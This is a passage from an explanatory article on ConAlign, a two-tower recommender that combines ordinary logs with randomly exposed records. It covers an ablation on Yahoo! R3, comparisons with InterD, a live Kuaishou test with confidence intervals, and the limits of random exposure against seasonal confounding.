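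ConAlign has two connected networks, called towers. The first learns from the ordinary log. The second takes the first tower's internal representation as input, learns from the random records, and produces the final scores. Learning from the random records alone would often make the second tower less accurate on ordinary traffic, so a penalty keeps its representation close to the first tower's. The penalty applies only to records that the first tower predicts better. Neither the penalty nor the random records can change the first tower.

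An ablation on Yahoo! R3 shows the contribution of each part. The scores are UAUC.

| | Test on self-chosen songs | Test on random songs |
|---|---|---|
| First tower only | 0.6569 | 0.6456 |
| Both towers, no penalty | 0.6294 | 0.6834 |
| Both towers, penalty on every record | 0.6530 | 0.6722 |
| ConAlign | 0.6535 | 0.6841 |

Adding the second tower and the random data produced nearly all the improvement on random songs. The penalty helped mainly by restoring most of the accuracy lost on songs that users chose themselves.

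ConAlign had the best UAUC on random items in all three datasets. It beat InterD, an earlier method with the same two aims, by 0.005 on Yahoo, 0.006 on Coat and 0.012 on KuaiRand. It also trained about 86 times faster on Yahoo. But half of the random ratings went into training and another tenth into validation. That left 1,856 for the Coat test, or about six per user, so the Coat result is even noisier than PUID's. ConAlign's task was also easier than that of methods such as the deconfounded recommender, which use no random ratings.

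In a live test on 10% of Kuaishou's traffic, ConAlign raised the number of daily users by 0.069% (95% confidence interval 0.01–0.13%) and the number of videos watched to the end by 0.277% (0.11–0.45%). Watch time rose by 0.075%, but the interval includes zero (−0.06% to 0.20%). The number of topics in which users showed a sustained interest rose by 0.097% (0.01–0.18%). These effects are small, though even a small gain in daily users matters to a platform this large. Zhang and colleagues describe the share of random videos as negligible but give no figure, and they don't measure the loss from having users view them.

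Random exposure would not remove the link between ice cream and T-shirts, because the season affects both purchases whatever the shop displays. If the shop had shown T-shirts to randomly chosen customers all year, 26% of the ice-cream buyers among them would still have bought one, compared with 10.6% of the others. A continuous stream of random records at least includes customers from the current season, but to follow a change in the weather, the model has to give less weight to older records, and random records are already scarce.
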